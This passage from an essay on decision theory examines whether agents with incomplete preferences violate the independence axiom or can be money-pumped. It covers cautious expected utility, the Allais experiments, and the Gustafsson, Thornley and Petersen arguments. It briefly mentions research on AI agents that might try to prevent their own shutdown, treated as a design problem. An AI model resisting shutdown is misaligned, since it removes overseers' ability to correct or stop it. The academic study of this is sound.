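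On this account, people who make Allais choices need not be confused or have a settled attitude that conflicts with independence. But it does not explain why most people take the riskier option in the second choice. For that, Levi's rule would need another tie-breaker, such as the size of the top prize. A finer measure of security would make this problem worse. In the second choice, the chance of winning nothing is 89 per cent with the safer option and 90 per cent with the riskier one, so someone who also compared those chances would take the safer option both times.

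Some Allais patterns also appear when the options do not differ in security, measured by the worst result. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note, Kahneman and Tversky found that 86 per cent of people preferred a 90 per cent chance of 3,000 to a 45 per cent chance of 6,000. When both chances were tiny but in the same ratio, 73 per cent preferred the chance of 6,000. All four options could leave people with nothing, so people must have had some other motive than security.

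Using security to break ties can also lead to cyclic choices. Suppose the agent undecided between x and √x faces these options two at a time: a coin toss for $100 or nothing, a sure $24, and a ticket that pays $900 with a 10 per cent chance and $1 otherwise.

- Both functions rank the toss above the $24, so the agent takes the toss.
- The functions disagree about the $24 and the ticket. The $24 has the better worst result, so the agent takes it.
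- The functions also disagree about the ticket and the toss. The ticket pays at least $1, so the agent takes the ticket.

Levi could accept this, since he denied that rational choice has to follow a single ranking. But it means his rule departs further from expected utility theory than one that only gave up completeness.

### The dispute with Maher

In *Levi on the Allais and Ellsberg Paradoxes*, the philosopher Patrick Maher (1989) objected to Levi's treatment of the problems, and Levi (1989) answered in *Reply to Maher*. In *On The Descriptive Adequacy of Levi's Decision Theory*, Maher and Kashima (1991) considered how well the theory describes people's choices, and Levi (1991) responded in *Reply to Maher and Kashima*.

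Levi presented his theory as an account of ideal rationality, so finding people who do not follow it would not refute it. But it explains why people make Allais choices only if those people have no settled view of what the prizes are worth and turn to security because of that. If so, people who are less sure of their preferences should make Allais choices more often.

The evidence that unsettled attitudes explain Allais choices is weak. Cubitt and colleagues found little sign of a link between the two in an experiment in Nottingham. But the experiment does not decisively test Levi's account, because it used valuations rather than direct choices, and people may not know how unsettled they are.

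In *Independence*, Maher (1993) went on to defend the independence axiom itself. He conceded that there is fairly strong evidence, at first sight, that many people reject it, since many people's choices appear to violate it and many do not find it compelling when they read it. But he argued that it follows from other premises that people widely endorse. If he is right, many people who reject independence are committed to it by their other beliefs. Levi can explain their choices without supposing this conflict, because they may respect independence wherever their utilities determine which option is better.

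### Valuing a gamble by the most cautious attitude

Cautious expected utility begins with a weaker version of the independence axiom, which David Dillenberger introduced in 2010 under the name Negative Certainty Independence. It applies to any lotteries A and C, any sure sum x and any probability p:

If A ≽ x, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ px + (1 − p)C

Under the weaker axiom, if a gamble is at least as good as a sure sum, it stays at least as good after we mix both with the same third lottery. The full independence axiom also requires the converse. Without the converse, someone who prefers a sure sum to a gamble may switch to the gamble once the sum is no longer certain.

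In the common-ratio problem, anyone who prefers an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 to a sure 3,000 must therefore find a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at least as good as a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Someone who prefers the sure 3,000 may prefer either gamble in the second choice. The axiom thus allows the Allais pattern but rules out the reverse pattern when the preferences are strict, and it has the same effect in the common-consequence problem.

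Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that preferences between money lotteries satisfy this axiom, along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money, if and only if there is a set W of increasing utility functions such that the agent ranks lotteries by

V(A) = the lowest value of c(A, u) for any u in W

Here c(A, u) is the certainty equivalent of A according to u. (If W is infinite and these certainty equivalents have no minimum, V(A) is their greatest lower bound.) For example, someone might think an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500. If they are cautious, they will pay at most $3,500 for it.

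The rule compares certainty equivalents rather than expected utilities because a sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every utility function, so caution can lower only the value of a gamble. In an earlier model by Fabio Maccheroni, the agent compares options by their lowest expected utility. Sure sums then have several possible values too, so that model does not explain the special appeal of certainty.

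Two utility functions are enough to produce the Allais pattern. In the paper's example, one is exponential, u(x) = −exp(−0.0002x), and the other is a power function, u(x) = x^0.8. The table shows what each option is worth as a sure sum:

| Option | Exponential function | Power function | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
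| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The cautious agent takes the sure 3,000 in the first choice, since it values the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 at only 2,904. In the second, it takes the 20 per cent chance of 4,000, which it values at about 535, over the 25 per cent chance of 3,000, which it values at 530. Neither utility function alone produces this pattern, because the safer option has the higher value both times under the exponential function, and the riskier option does under the power function. The agent switches because it uses the lower of the two values for each gamble, which comes from the exponential function for the 80 per cent chance and from the power function for the 20 and 25 per cent chances.

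If every prize is below 1,000, the power function always gives the lower value, so this agent acts as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Allais patterns appear only with larger prizes, which fits the experiments in which they became less common when the stakes fell. Theories in which people weight probabilities according to how the prizes rank, such as Buchak's, have more difficulty explaining this, because if they predict an Allais pattern for one range of prizes, they predict that a similar one can occur in any other range.

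### When caution leaves no trace

Not every unsettled agent that uses this rule will show an Allais pattern. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues warn about sets in which every function has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a gamble's certainty equivalent grows in proportion to its prizes. Under such a function, if a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25, a toss for $1,000 or nothing is worth $250. In such a set, the most risk-averse function gives the lowest certainty equivalent for every lottery, so the others never affect the agent's choices.

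For example, the agent undecided between x and √x has a cautious value for any lottery equal to the one that √x gives. It values the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 at 2,560, so it takes the sure 3,000. It values the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 at 187.50 and the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at 160, so it takes the safer option again. An observer would see an expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility and could not tell from its choices that it had ever been undecided.

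Under Levi's rule, the same agent takes the sure 3,000 because its worst outcome is better. Both options in the second choice can pay nothing, so the agent may take either. It may therefore show the Allais pattern under Levi's rule but not under cautious expected utility. Whether an agent violates independence thus depends on its decision rule as well as its set of utility functions.

### The comparisons that obey independence

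We can also start with a cautious agent's choices and ask which of its preferences satisfy independence. To find them, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define what they call the linear core of a preference relation. Lottery A is at least as good as B in the core exactly when

pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every p above 0 and up to 1

The core is the largest part of the agent's preferences that satisfies independence. The agent in the two-function example prefers the sure 3,000 to the 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but this preference reverses when both come with a 75 per cent chance of nothing, so it is not in the core. A preference for a sure 3,100 over the same gamble is in the core, because the sure sum is better under both functions and no mixture can reverse the preference. The core does not rank sure sums between 2,904 and about 3,026 against the gamble.

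The core therefore has a multi-utility representation, even though the agent's choices between lotteries are complete. The economists interpret the core as the comparisons the agent is confident about. On this interpretation, what looks like a stronger dislike of risk may partly be greater doubt about how lotteries compare. If two agents are cautious, and the second is confident about every comparison the first is confident about and some others, then the first is at least as risk-averse as the second.

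But the gaps in the core may differ from the gaps the agent started with. If an agent is undecided between the utility functions x and √x, caution makes it rank all options by √x. That ranking satisfies independence throughout, so the core of the agent's choices is complete even though its original preferences had gaps. A core with gaps also does not prove that the agent began with gaps, because an agent that always had complete preferences could satisfy Negative Certainty Independence and make exactly the same choices.

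### Why there is only one cautious completion

Suppose an agent's initial preferences have gaps but satisfy transitivity, independence and the continuity condition for multi-utility representations, and the agent prefers more money to less. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a completion of these preferences cautious if it follows the rule "when in doubt, go with certainty", favouring a sure sum over a lottery whenever the agent does not already find the lottery at least as good. The completion must also keep the agent's existing preferences, rank all lotteries transitively, favour more money and give every lottery a certainty equivalent.

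Only one completion satisfies these conditions, as the case of the agent undecided between the utility functions x and √x shows. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $50 under x and $25 under √x.

1. Take any sure sum above $25, such as $26. The function √x ranks the toss below it, so the agent does not already find the toss at least as good. Caution favours the $26. The same is true of $25.01 and of every other sum above $25, so the completion cannot value the toss at more than $25.
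2. Take any sure sum below $25, such as $24. Both functions rank the toss above it, so the agent already prefers the toss. The completion has to keep that preference, so it cannot value the toss at less than $25.
3. The completion must therefore value the toss at exactly $25.

By the same argument, the value of every other lottery must be its lowest certainty equivalent. Transitivity then requires the completion to rank any two lotteries by those values, so no other cautious completion is possible. This ranking keeps all the agent's existing preferences, because if every function ranks A at least as high as B, then A's lowest certainty equivalent is at least as high as B's.

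The rule applies directly only to choices between a gamble and a sure sum, but it also settles choices between two gambles. In the two-function example, the agent starts with no preference between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. The rule does not directly rank these gambles, because neither is certain. But it fixes their values at about 530 and 535, and transitivity then requires the agent to prefer the chance of 4,000. In the first choice, the agent prefers the sure 3,000 as a direct result of the rule. Together, the two preferences violate independence.

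### Caution about other trade-offs

In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2024), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva extended their idea to people who are unsure how to trade one good for another. Their model produces an endowment effect, in which people ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose someone is unsure whether a mug is worth $4 or $8 to them. If they judge each trade by the less favourable value, they will pay at most $4 for the mug but will not sell it for less than $8.

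In the new model, the endowment effect arises even when people treat gains and losses symmetrically, whereas economists often explain it by supposing that losses weigh more heavily than gains. The model also captures the certainty effect. For choices involving risk, it implies that people either dislike losses more than they like equal gains or weigh the two equally, but this attitude is unrelated to the endowment effect. Caution about uncertain values can therefore explain more than Allais choices, but this does not show that it is the right explanation of those choices.

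### How well does cautious expected utility fit the evidence?

The theory was partly based on evidence that Allais patterns are more common when one option is certain. When John Conlisk changed Allais's lotteries so that every option had some chance of each prize, the share of people violating expected utility fell from about half to about 32 per cent. But by 2015 nobody had tested Negative Certainty Independence comprehensively, and some experiments had already found the reverse pattern, which the axiom forbids.

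Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, tested the axiom with a much wider range of gambles than usual. They asked people to choose between a sure $20 and each of 45 lotteries over prizes of $10, $20 and $30. The same people also chose between versions of these options mixed with a sure $10, which left a 75, 50 or 25 per cent chance of the original option. Most earlier experiments used gambles that people tended to reject in favour of the sure sum, which made the usual Allais pattern easier to find than its reverse. Jain and Nielsen included many gambles that people would accept.

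The 118 people in the main treatment violated independence in a quarter of their paired choices. After mixing, they switched to the riskier option in 15 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the sure $20, and to the safer option in 39 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the gamble. About two thirds of all violations were switches from the gamble to the safer option, a pattern that violates Negative Certainty Independence.

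Simple mistakes could produce some of this difference. Suppose everyone prefers the sure $20 to a gamble, both before and after mixing, but picks the wrong option 20 per cent of the time. Of the people who choose the sure $20 first, 20 per cent will switch when they see the mixed version. Those who choose the gamble first have made a mistake, so 80 per cent of them will switch. Jain and Nielsen therefore compared gambles that a majority accepted with gambles that a similar majority rejected. The reverse pattern remained more common. This makes noise a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the share of a group that chooses an option doesn't show how strongly each person prefers it.

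The results were similar when Jain and Nielsen mixed the options with an equal chance of all three prizes, and when they lowered the smallest prize to zero. When they replaced the sure $20 with a lottery that paid $20 with a 90 per cent chance and $10 or $30 with a 5 per cent chance each, violations of independence fell only slightly, from 25 to 22 per cent. Certainty itself therefore had at most a small effect. This also counts against Levi's account, because the replacement can pay as little as $10 and so no longer has a better worst result than the gambles that can pay $10.

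Cautious expected utility can explain why people stop showing the Allais pattern when prizes are small, but it rules out the reverse pattern at any stakes when one option is certain. Its defenders would therefore have to attribute the reversals in these low-stakes choices to errors or accept that many people follow some other rule.

The theory also predicts that people gain nothing by mixing a gamble with a sure sum. If the sum is above the gamble's cautious value, at least one utility function ranks the mixture below the sum, so a cautious agent prefers the sum. If the sum is below that value, every function ranks the mixture below the gamble. Yet most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students mixed a coin toss with a range of sure sums. They behaved more like people whose preferences were still incomplete than like people who had completed them by caution.

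Another problem is that cautious expected utility relaxes only independence, which may not be the axiom people violate most. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all the axioms of expected utility together, separately for each participant. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from a complete and transitive ranking, or from the principle that better chances of more money are better. People who fill gaps in their preferences differently from one choice to the next would fail to follow a single ranking, but so would people who make errors. Neither gaps nor caution explains a choice that gives worse chances of more money, since every utility function in the set ranks that option lower.

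### Gaps do not break independence

The two-function example also shows how much depends on the way an agent fills its gaps. The exponential and power functions disagree in both of Allais's common-ratio choices, so the agent begins with a gap in each. Different rules then give different results:

| Rule | First choice | Second choice | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest certainty equivalent | sure 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | Allais |
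| Use the highest certainty equivalent | 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | reverse |
| Compare the worst results | sure 3,000 | either | Allais, or safer both times |
| Always use the exponential function | sure 3,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | safer both times |
| Always use the power function | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | riskier both times |

The agent's original preferences satisfy independence in every row. Caution violates the axiom because it can use different functions to value different lotteries. Boldness violates it for the same reason but in the opposite direction, and could explain some of the reversals that Jain and Nielsen found. Comparing the worst results violates it by using something other than expected utility. An agent that uses one function, or one fixed blend of the two, for every choice fills all the gaps in its preferences without violating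 independence.

Allais choices are therefore poor evidence that an agent's attitudes are unsettled, and knowing that they are unsettled gives us no particular reason to expect such choices. An argument that agents should fill the gaps in their preferences doesn't establish the convergence claim either, because the unique cautious completion has no gaps and can still violate independence.

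## Can an agent with preference gaps be exploited?

An agent with preference gaps can make a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss, but its preferences never require it to. It can avoid such losses without filling the gaps if it follows a rule of remembering what it has turned down and refusing anything worse. This weakens the convergence claim, because the threat of exploitation is the main reason its defenders give for expecting capable agents to have complete preferences. They can still argue that the rule is irrational, or that an agent following it will behave as if its preferences were complete.

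### Trading $40 for $30

Take the agent that is undecided between the utility functions x and √x. It has a sure $40, and a trader offers it two swaps:

1. the $40 for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing
2. the toss, before anyone flips the coin, for a sure $30

The toss is worth $50 by one function and $25 by the other, so the agent has no preference between the toss and $40, or between the toss and $30. It can swap $40 for the toss, and then the toss for $30, without going against its preferences at either step. But it then has $30 when it could have kept $40, which both functions rank higher. Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997.

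The loss depends on three assumptions about the agent. It may choose either option when there is a preference gap between them. It ignores options it has already given up, so the lost $40 does not affect its choice about the second swap. It also does not plan ahead. An agent that considered both offers together could see that accepting both is worse than refusing both.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the pump is a poor way to make money, as Gustafsson admits in his defence of completeness. If the agent decides on each swap at random, with even chances, the trader's average profit is zero. Half the time the agent keeps the $40. A quarter of the time it accepts both swaps, and the trader gains $10. In the remaining quarter it accepts the toss and keeps it, so the trader has taken $40 for a gamble that pays out $50 on average.

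Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing, because the agent's preferences permit the trades but do not require them. The agent could protect itself by refusing every swap it does not positively prefer, but it could then miss out on a sure gain. Suppose it starts with $30 and can swap that for the toss, and then the toss for $40. It would refuse the first swap and stay at $30 when it could have had $40 for certain.

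### A pump for cautious planners

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would refuse the first of the trader's two swaps, and then uses the reason for refusing to build a money pump that the agent cannot escape. He starts from the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so accepting both swaps is irrational. If a series of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, he argues, at least one of the choices must be irrational. It cannot be the second, because by then the $40 is gone and the agent has no preference between the toss and the $30, so it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so accepting the toss is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep it.

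This reasoning supports a rule he calls precautionary backward induction. Backward induction means predicting what you would choose at the last step, using that prediction to choose at the step before, and so on back to the start. For an agent with preference gaps, several outcomes may be possible at a later step. The precautionary rule forbids choosing X over Y if some possible outcome of X is worse than some possible outcome of Y, and no possible outcome of Y is worse than any possible outcome of X.

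An agent that follows this rule keeps its $40 in the two-swap pump but loses money in Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump. In a version of that pump for the undecided agent, the agent has $40 and knows that it will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39 | it gets offer 2 |
| 2 | $38 | it gets offer 3 |
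| 3 | a toss for $100 or nothing | it gets offer 4 |
| 4 | a toss for $98 or nothing | it keeps the $40 |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, it has no preference between the $40 and the $98 toss, so it might choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might lead to the $98 toss, which is worse than the $100 toss, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the $100 toss. Precaution tells it to accept.
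3. At offer 2, the choice is therefore between $38 and the $100 toss. The agent has no preference, so it might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might lead to $38, which is worse than $39, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to $39. Precaution tells it to accept.

The agent ends with $39, although it could have kept the $40 by refusing all four offers. An agent that maximised the expected value of either function alone would have refused the first offer. Gustafsson also shows how a trader could chain such offers to extract a large sum.

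A common objection to backward induction is that it assumes agents will trust themselves to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson reworks his argument to avoid this assumption. If refusing offer 2 is irrational, for example, a rational agent that reached it would take the $38. At offer 1, the agent is therefore choosing between $39 and $38, so it takes the $39.

In a money pump by the economist Peter Hammond, the agent first chooses between two menus, one with $39 and the $100 toss and the other with $40 and the $98 toss. Precaution doesn't help it choose, because with either menu it may end up with a slightly worse version of something on the other. Gustafsson does not rely on this pump, because the trader might only exchange the $40 for a toss, which need not profit the trader or harm the agent.

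Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, so it doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet these offers. He holds that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force an agent to be irrational. Someone predicting how real agents will turn out has more reason to care whether such situations ever arise.

### Never take less than you turned down

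Thornley replies that no theorem proves what the convergence argument needs, which is that agents that cannot be described as maximising expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. Writers on AI often attribute this claim to "coherence theorems", but he checked the results they cite and found it in none of them. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Leonard Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey derive expected utility from axioms about preference, without mentioning dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs, and Wald's theorem assumes complete preferences.

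Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook preferences without cycles for a full ranking.

Gustafsson's arguments are not theorems either, because they rest on debatable assumptions about rational choice. He uses completeness as a premise when he defends transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom, although his money pump against the clearest violations of independence does not need it. If the argument for completeness fails, most of his case for expected utility is in doubt.

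Thornley then proposes that agents with gaps should never choose an option they find worse than one they have already turned down. In the two-swap pump, an agent that gives up $40 for the toss will then refuse to swap the toss for $30, so an agent following the rule ends with either the $40 or the toss. It may still swap the toss for $45, since that is not worse than the $40 it gave up.

The rule also blocks the other two pumps, if making a choice that rules out an option counts as turning it down. In Hammond's pump, an agent that picks the first menu has turned down $40, so it will not take the $39. If it picks the second menu, it has turned down the $100 toss, so it will not take the $98 toss.

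In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that follows Thornley's rule will not accept $38 after refusing $39, or the $98 toss after refusing the $100 toss. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the $40 or the $100 toss. The agent prefers the $40 to $39 and does not find the toss worse than $39. If it knows that it will follow the rule, precaution now requires it to refuse the $39.

Thornley also argues that his rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule made the agent choose C over B, although it prefers B to C. The rule could forbid B only because the agent had already turned down something better, A. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C, so it gave up A for a choice between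 two worse options. An agent with foresight would not do this, just as nobody would give up $40 for a choice between $30 and $20.

### Petersen's result

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves more general results, which also cover sequences that include chance events. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Opportunism is stricter than Gustafsson's standard. Gustafsson does not count missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because agents with perfectly reasonable preferences can be unable to avoid it when the offers never end.

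Under Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent starts each step by setting aside any open plans that its preferences rule out. Among the rest, it picks any plan that was not worse than another available plan at an earlier step. The agent uses these earlier comparisons only to choose among the remaining plans, so it never has to choose a plan when it prefers another that is still open.

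The first part of the rule comes from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). In Bradley's version, an agent discards any option if it prefers another to it, and then anything it finds exactly as good as a discarded option. Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or even transitive, but only "Suzumura consistent", meaning they contain no cycle in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next.

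Petersen proves that an agent following the full rule will never carry out a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another that was available at the start. The proof needs several conditions:

- The agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent and stay the same throughout.
- The number of possible plans is finite, and the agent knows what choices and chance events may lie ahead.
- The agent has precise beliefs about how likely those events are.
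- If the agent simply picks an acceptable plan at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what it plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from the end does not need this condition.

Petersen also shows that working backwards with Bradley's version alone does not guarantee that the agent is opportunistic. The agent also has to take account of the plans it gave up.

The results do not cover every kind of unsettled attitude to risk. When chance is involved, Petersen assumes that the agent compares plans by their expected value under each function in a set. This assumption fits the agent undecided between x and √x, but not an agent undecided between two ways of weighting probabilities, whose preferences may violate independence.

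Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, reached a similar conclusion from a puzzle about choosing between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari. He argues that agents can have preference gaps and still choose rationally over time, but only if the relationship between what an agent prefers and what it may rationally choose is subtler than decision theorists usually assume.

### Is it irrational to let the past decide?

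Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy, proposed by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which agents keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy. But he cannot see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan. Once the agent has swapped its $40 for the toss, the $40 is a sunk cost, and he thinks only the agent's preference between the toss and the $30 should matter.

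However, attending to sunk costs is a mistake because it leads people to choose things they like less, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The agent does not like the toss less than the $30, so it does not make this mistake by keeping the toss. It needs some way to decide between them, and remembering the $40 protects it from a loss.

If a capable agent can refuse the $30, and has a reason to, then the threat of exploitation is not a good reason to predict that its preferences will become complete. Critics of the convergence claim therefore do not have to show that taking the $30 would be irrational, as Gustafsson supposes they do.

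Gustafsson's argument is least convincing when the agent is certain it will keep the toss. He replies that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent believes it will do later. But for this agent, accepting the first swap is just a way of choosing the toss over $40, which its preferences allow. It would be strange if a later offer it is certain to refuse made that choice irrational.

The complaint that these arguments ignore memory also comes up in discussions of cyclic preferences, such as the forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*. Memory helps less there, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can escape some pumps only by acting against a preference. An agent with preference gaps never has to do this if it meets Petersen's conditions.

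Incomplete preferences may even be easier to defend here than complete ones. If an agent with complete preferences preferred neither side of either swap, it would be indifferent about both, which violates transitivity because it prefers $40 to $30. Having a preference gap in each swap does not violate transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) studies the general form of the argument that uses small changes to show that preferences are incomplete. It finds that such arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and suggests that they reveal one only if the preferences are complete.

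### What the agent must remember and foresee

An agent without memory cannot follow Thornley's rule. When someone offers it $30 for the toss, it cannot tell whether it gave up $40 earlier. It could protect itself by using the utility function √x to settle every gap, but it would then choose as an agent with complete preferences does. The exploitation argument is therefore stronger for agents that cannot keep a record of their choices.

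The record can be short, however. An agent that has turned down both $40 and $35 needs to remember only the $40, because anything worse than $35 is also worse than $40. If the agent knows all the offers in advance, it can choose a plan at the start and remember the plan instead.

An agent that remembers its earlier choices can avoid the two-swap pump even if the second offer comes as a surprise. But surprises can cause trouble for Thornley's rule. Suppose the agent swaps its $40 for the toss, and the trader then cancels the toss and offers a choice between $30 and $20. Thornley's rule forbids both. Under Petersen's rule, the agent looks back only to break ties, so it takes the $30. It has still lost $10, but that is because it didn't know what was coming. An agent that maximised the expected value of x would have lost the same amount.

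Assuming foresight is fair when testing the exploitation argument, because Gustafsson also requires the victim to know what offers are coming. Thornley makes a similar assumption in his later work on whether AI agents would try to prevent their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists choice by backward induction among the six assumptions of his theorem.

### Does the agent behave as if its preferences were complete?

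Some critics in the discussions of Thornley's post accept that an agent with preference gaps can avoid sure losses, but say that it does so by acting as if its preferences were complete. They object that decision theory is about behaviour, not about how an agent represents its preferences internally. An agent that remembers its past choices and sticks to them looks from the outside like one without gaps. In the two-swap pump, for instance, the agent takes the toss over $40 and then refuses to exchange the toss for $30. Both choices are consistent with maximising the expected value of x.

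A utility function that fits a finished sequence of choices can predict the next sequence only if the agent has some reason to keep following that function. Without such a reason, the agent may start again with a new set of offers and take $30 over the same toss, and no single utility function that rises with money fits both sequences.

Inferring preferences from choices, as economists do in revealed preference theory, also risks assuming the conclusion. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that this theory assumes completeness, so it has no room for options that an agent cannot compare. If an observer treats every choice as a preference, the agent will seem to prefer whatever it chose, even when it could not compare the options.

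The AI researcher John Wentworth made a more specific objection in the discussion of Petersen's post. He argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the rule merely "frontloads" filling the gaps. Wentworth was interested in using gaps to design AI systems that do not interfere with their own shutdown buttons. For that purpose, he said, a system's actual behavior matters, not the other plans it might have picked.

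Petersen replied that picking a plan does not create a preference for it. If the agent can have $30, $40 or the toss, and picks the toss, it may still pick the $40 when it gets the same choice again. Petersen likened the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

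Wentworth and Petersen are talking about different kinds of prediction. Someone who has seen the agent start on a plan may be able to predict the rest of its choices as accurately as those of an expected-utility maximiser, but nobody can predict from its preferences alone which plan it will start on. The convergence claim is supposed to help with the second kind of prediction, because it is about agents that nobody has yet observed.

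### Will the gaps close over time?

An agent that remembers everything it has turned down loses freedom over time. At first, the undecided agent may choose either the $100 toss or a sure sum, if the sum is between $25 and $50. Once it has turned down $40 for the toss, it will refuse to exchange the toss for any smaller sum, so the range narrows to between $40 and $50. If it then turns down $45, the range narrows to between $45 and $50. In general, Thornley's rule settles a choice between two options once the agent has turned down something better than one of them but nothing better than the other. A long enough history of offers could make the agent behave much like a maximiser.

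Petersen calls this process trammelling and tries to show that it has limits. If the agent knows from the start what choices it may face, Petersen argues, its plan already covers them and no further trammelling occurs. If unforeseen choices arise but bring no new options, the agent remains as free as before. If they do bring new options, Petersen proves a limit by sorting all the options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

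This limit does not help the agent with an unsettled attitude to risk. Options fall into such classes only if comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent that can compare A with B and B with C can also compare A with C. The undecided agent prefers both $40 and the toss to $20 but cannot compare $40 with the toss, so its gambles for money do not divide into separate classes.

Another of Petersen's results does not require comparability to be transitive, but it still assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and that no chance events occur between its choices. Under those conditions, the agent can still choose among options it cannot compare, as long as it has encountered nothing better than any of them. Some preference gaps therefore remain, but how many depends on which offers the agent has encountered.

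Whether the agent can be exploited also depends on whether it treats its choices as separate. Suppose it can choose between $40 and a coin toss on Monday, and between $30 and another toss on Tuesday, with each toss paying $100 or nothing. If it considers each day alone, it can take Monday's toss and Tuesday's $30 without going against any preference. But if it knows about both offers and cares about its total winnings, this plan is dominated, because taking Monday's $40 and Tuesday's toss gives it the same gamble and $10 more. A farsighted agent therefore has fewer acceptable plans than one that considers each day alone. It may still have more than one, in which case two farsighted agents with identical preferences can follow different plans without either accepting a sure loss.

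## Is breaking independence worse than having gaps?

An agent with preference gaps can protect itself from sure losses without acting against any of its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy independence, which they may not if it hasn't settled how to weight probabilities. An agent that breaks independence can be worse off, because it may have to either accept a loss it could have avoided or refuse an option it prefers. How much this matters depends on whether a rational agent must make each later choice as if nothing had come before it.

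### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's rule works for any number of outcomes. List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The lottery's risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. The function r runs from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, and never falls as p rises. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that r represents an attitude separate from how much the agent values outcomes and how likely it thinks they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choosing r to deciding how much weight to give the interests of one's luckier possible future selves.

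To apply the rule to Allais's common-consequence problem, let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2:

| Option | Value if r(p) = p | Value if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: $1m for sure | 1 | 1 |
| First choice: 10% chance of $5m, 89% of $1m, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of $1m | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of $5m | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

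With r(p) = p², the riskier option in the first choice is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent takes the sure million. In the second choice it takes the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, which completes the Allais pattern. With r(p) = p, it takes the riskier option in both choices.

In both choices, the riskier option lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point in return for a 10 per cent chance of the larger prize. With r(p) = p², the chance of the larger prize has a weight of 0.01 in both choices. But the lost percentage point reduces the weight on winning anything by 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100 to 99 per cent, and by only 0.0021 when it falls from 11 to 10 per cent.

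### When the agent has not settled on a weighting

Now suppose the agent has not decided between r(p) = p and r(p) = p², and prefers one lottery to another only when both weightings support the preference. In the second Allais choice, both weightings favour the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so the agent prefers it. The weightings give opposite rankings in the first choice, so the agent's preferences have a gap there.

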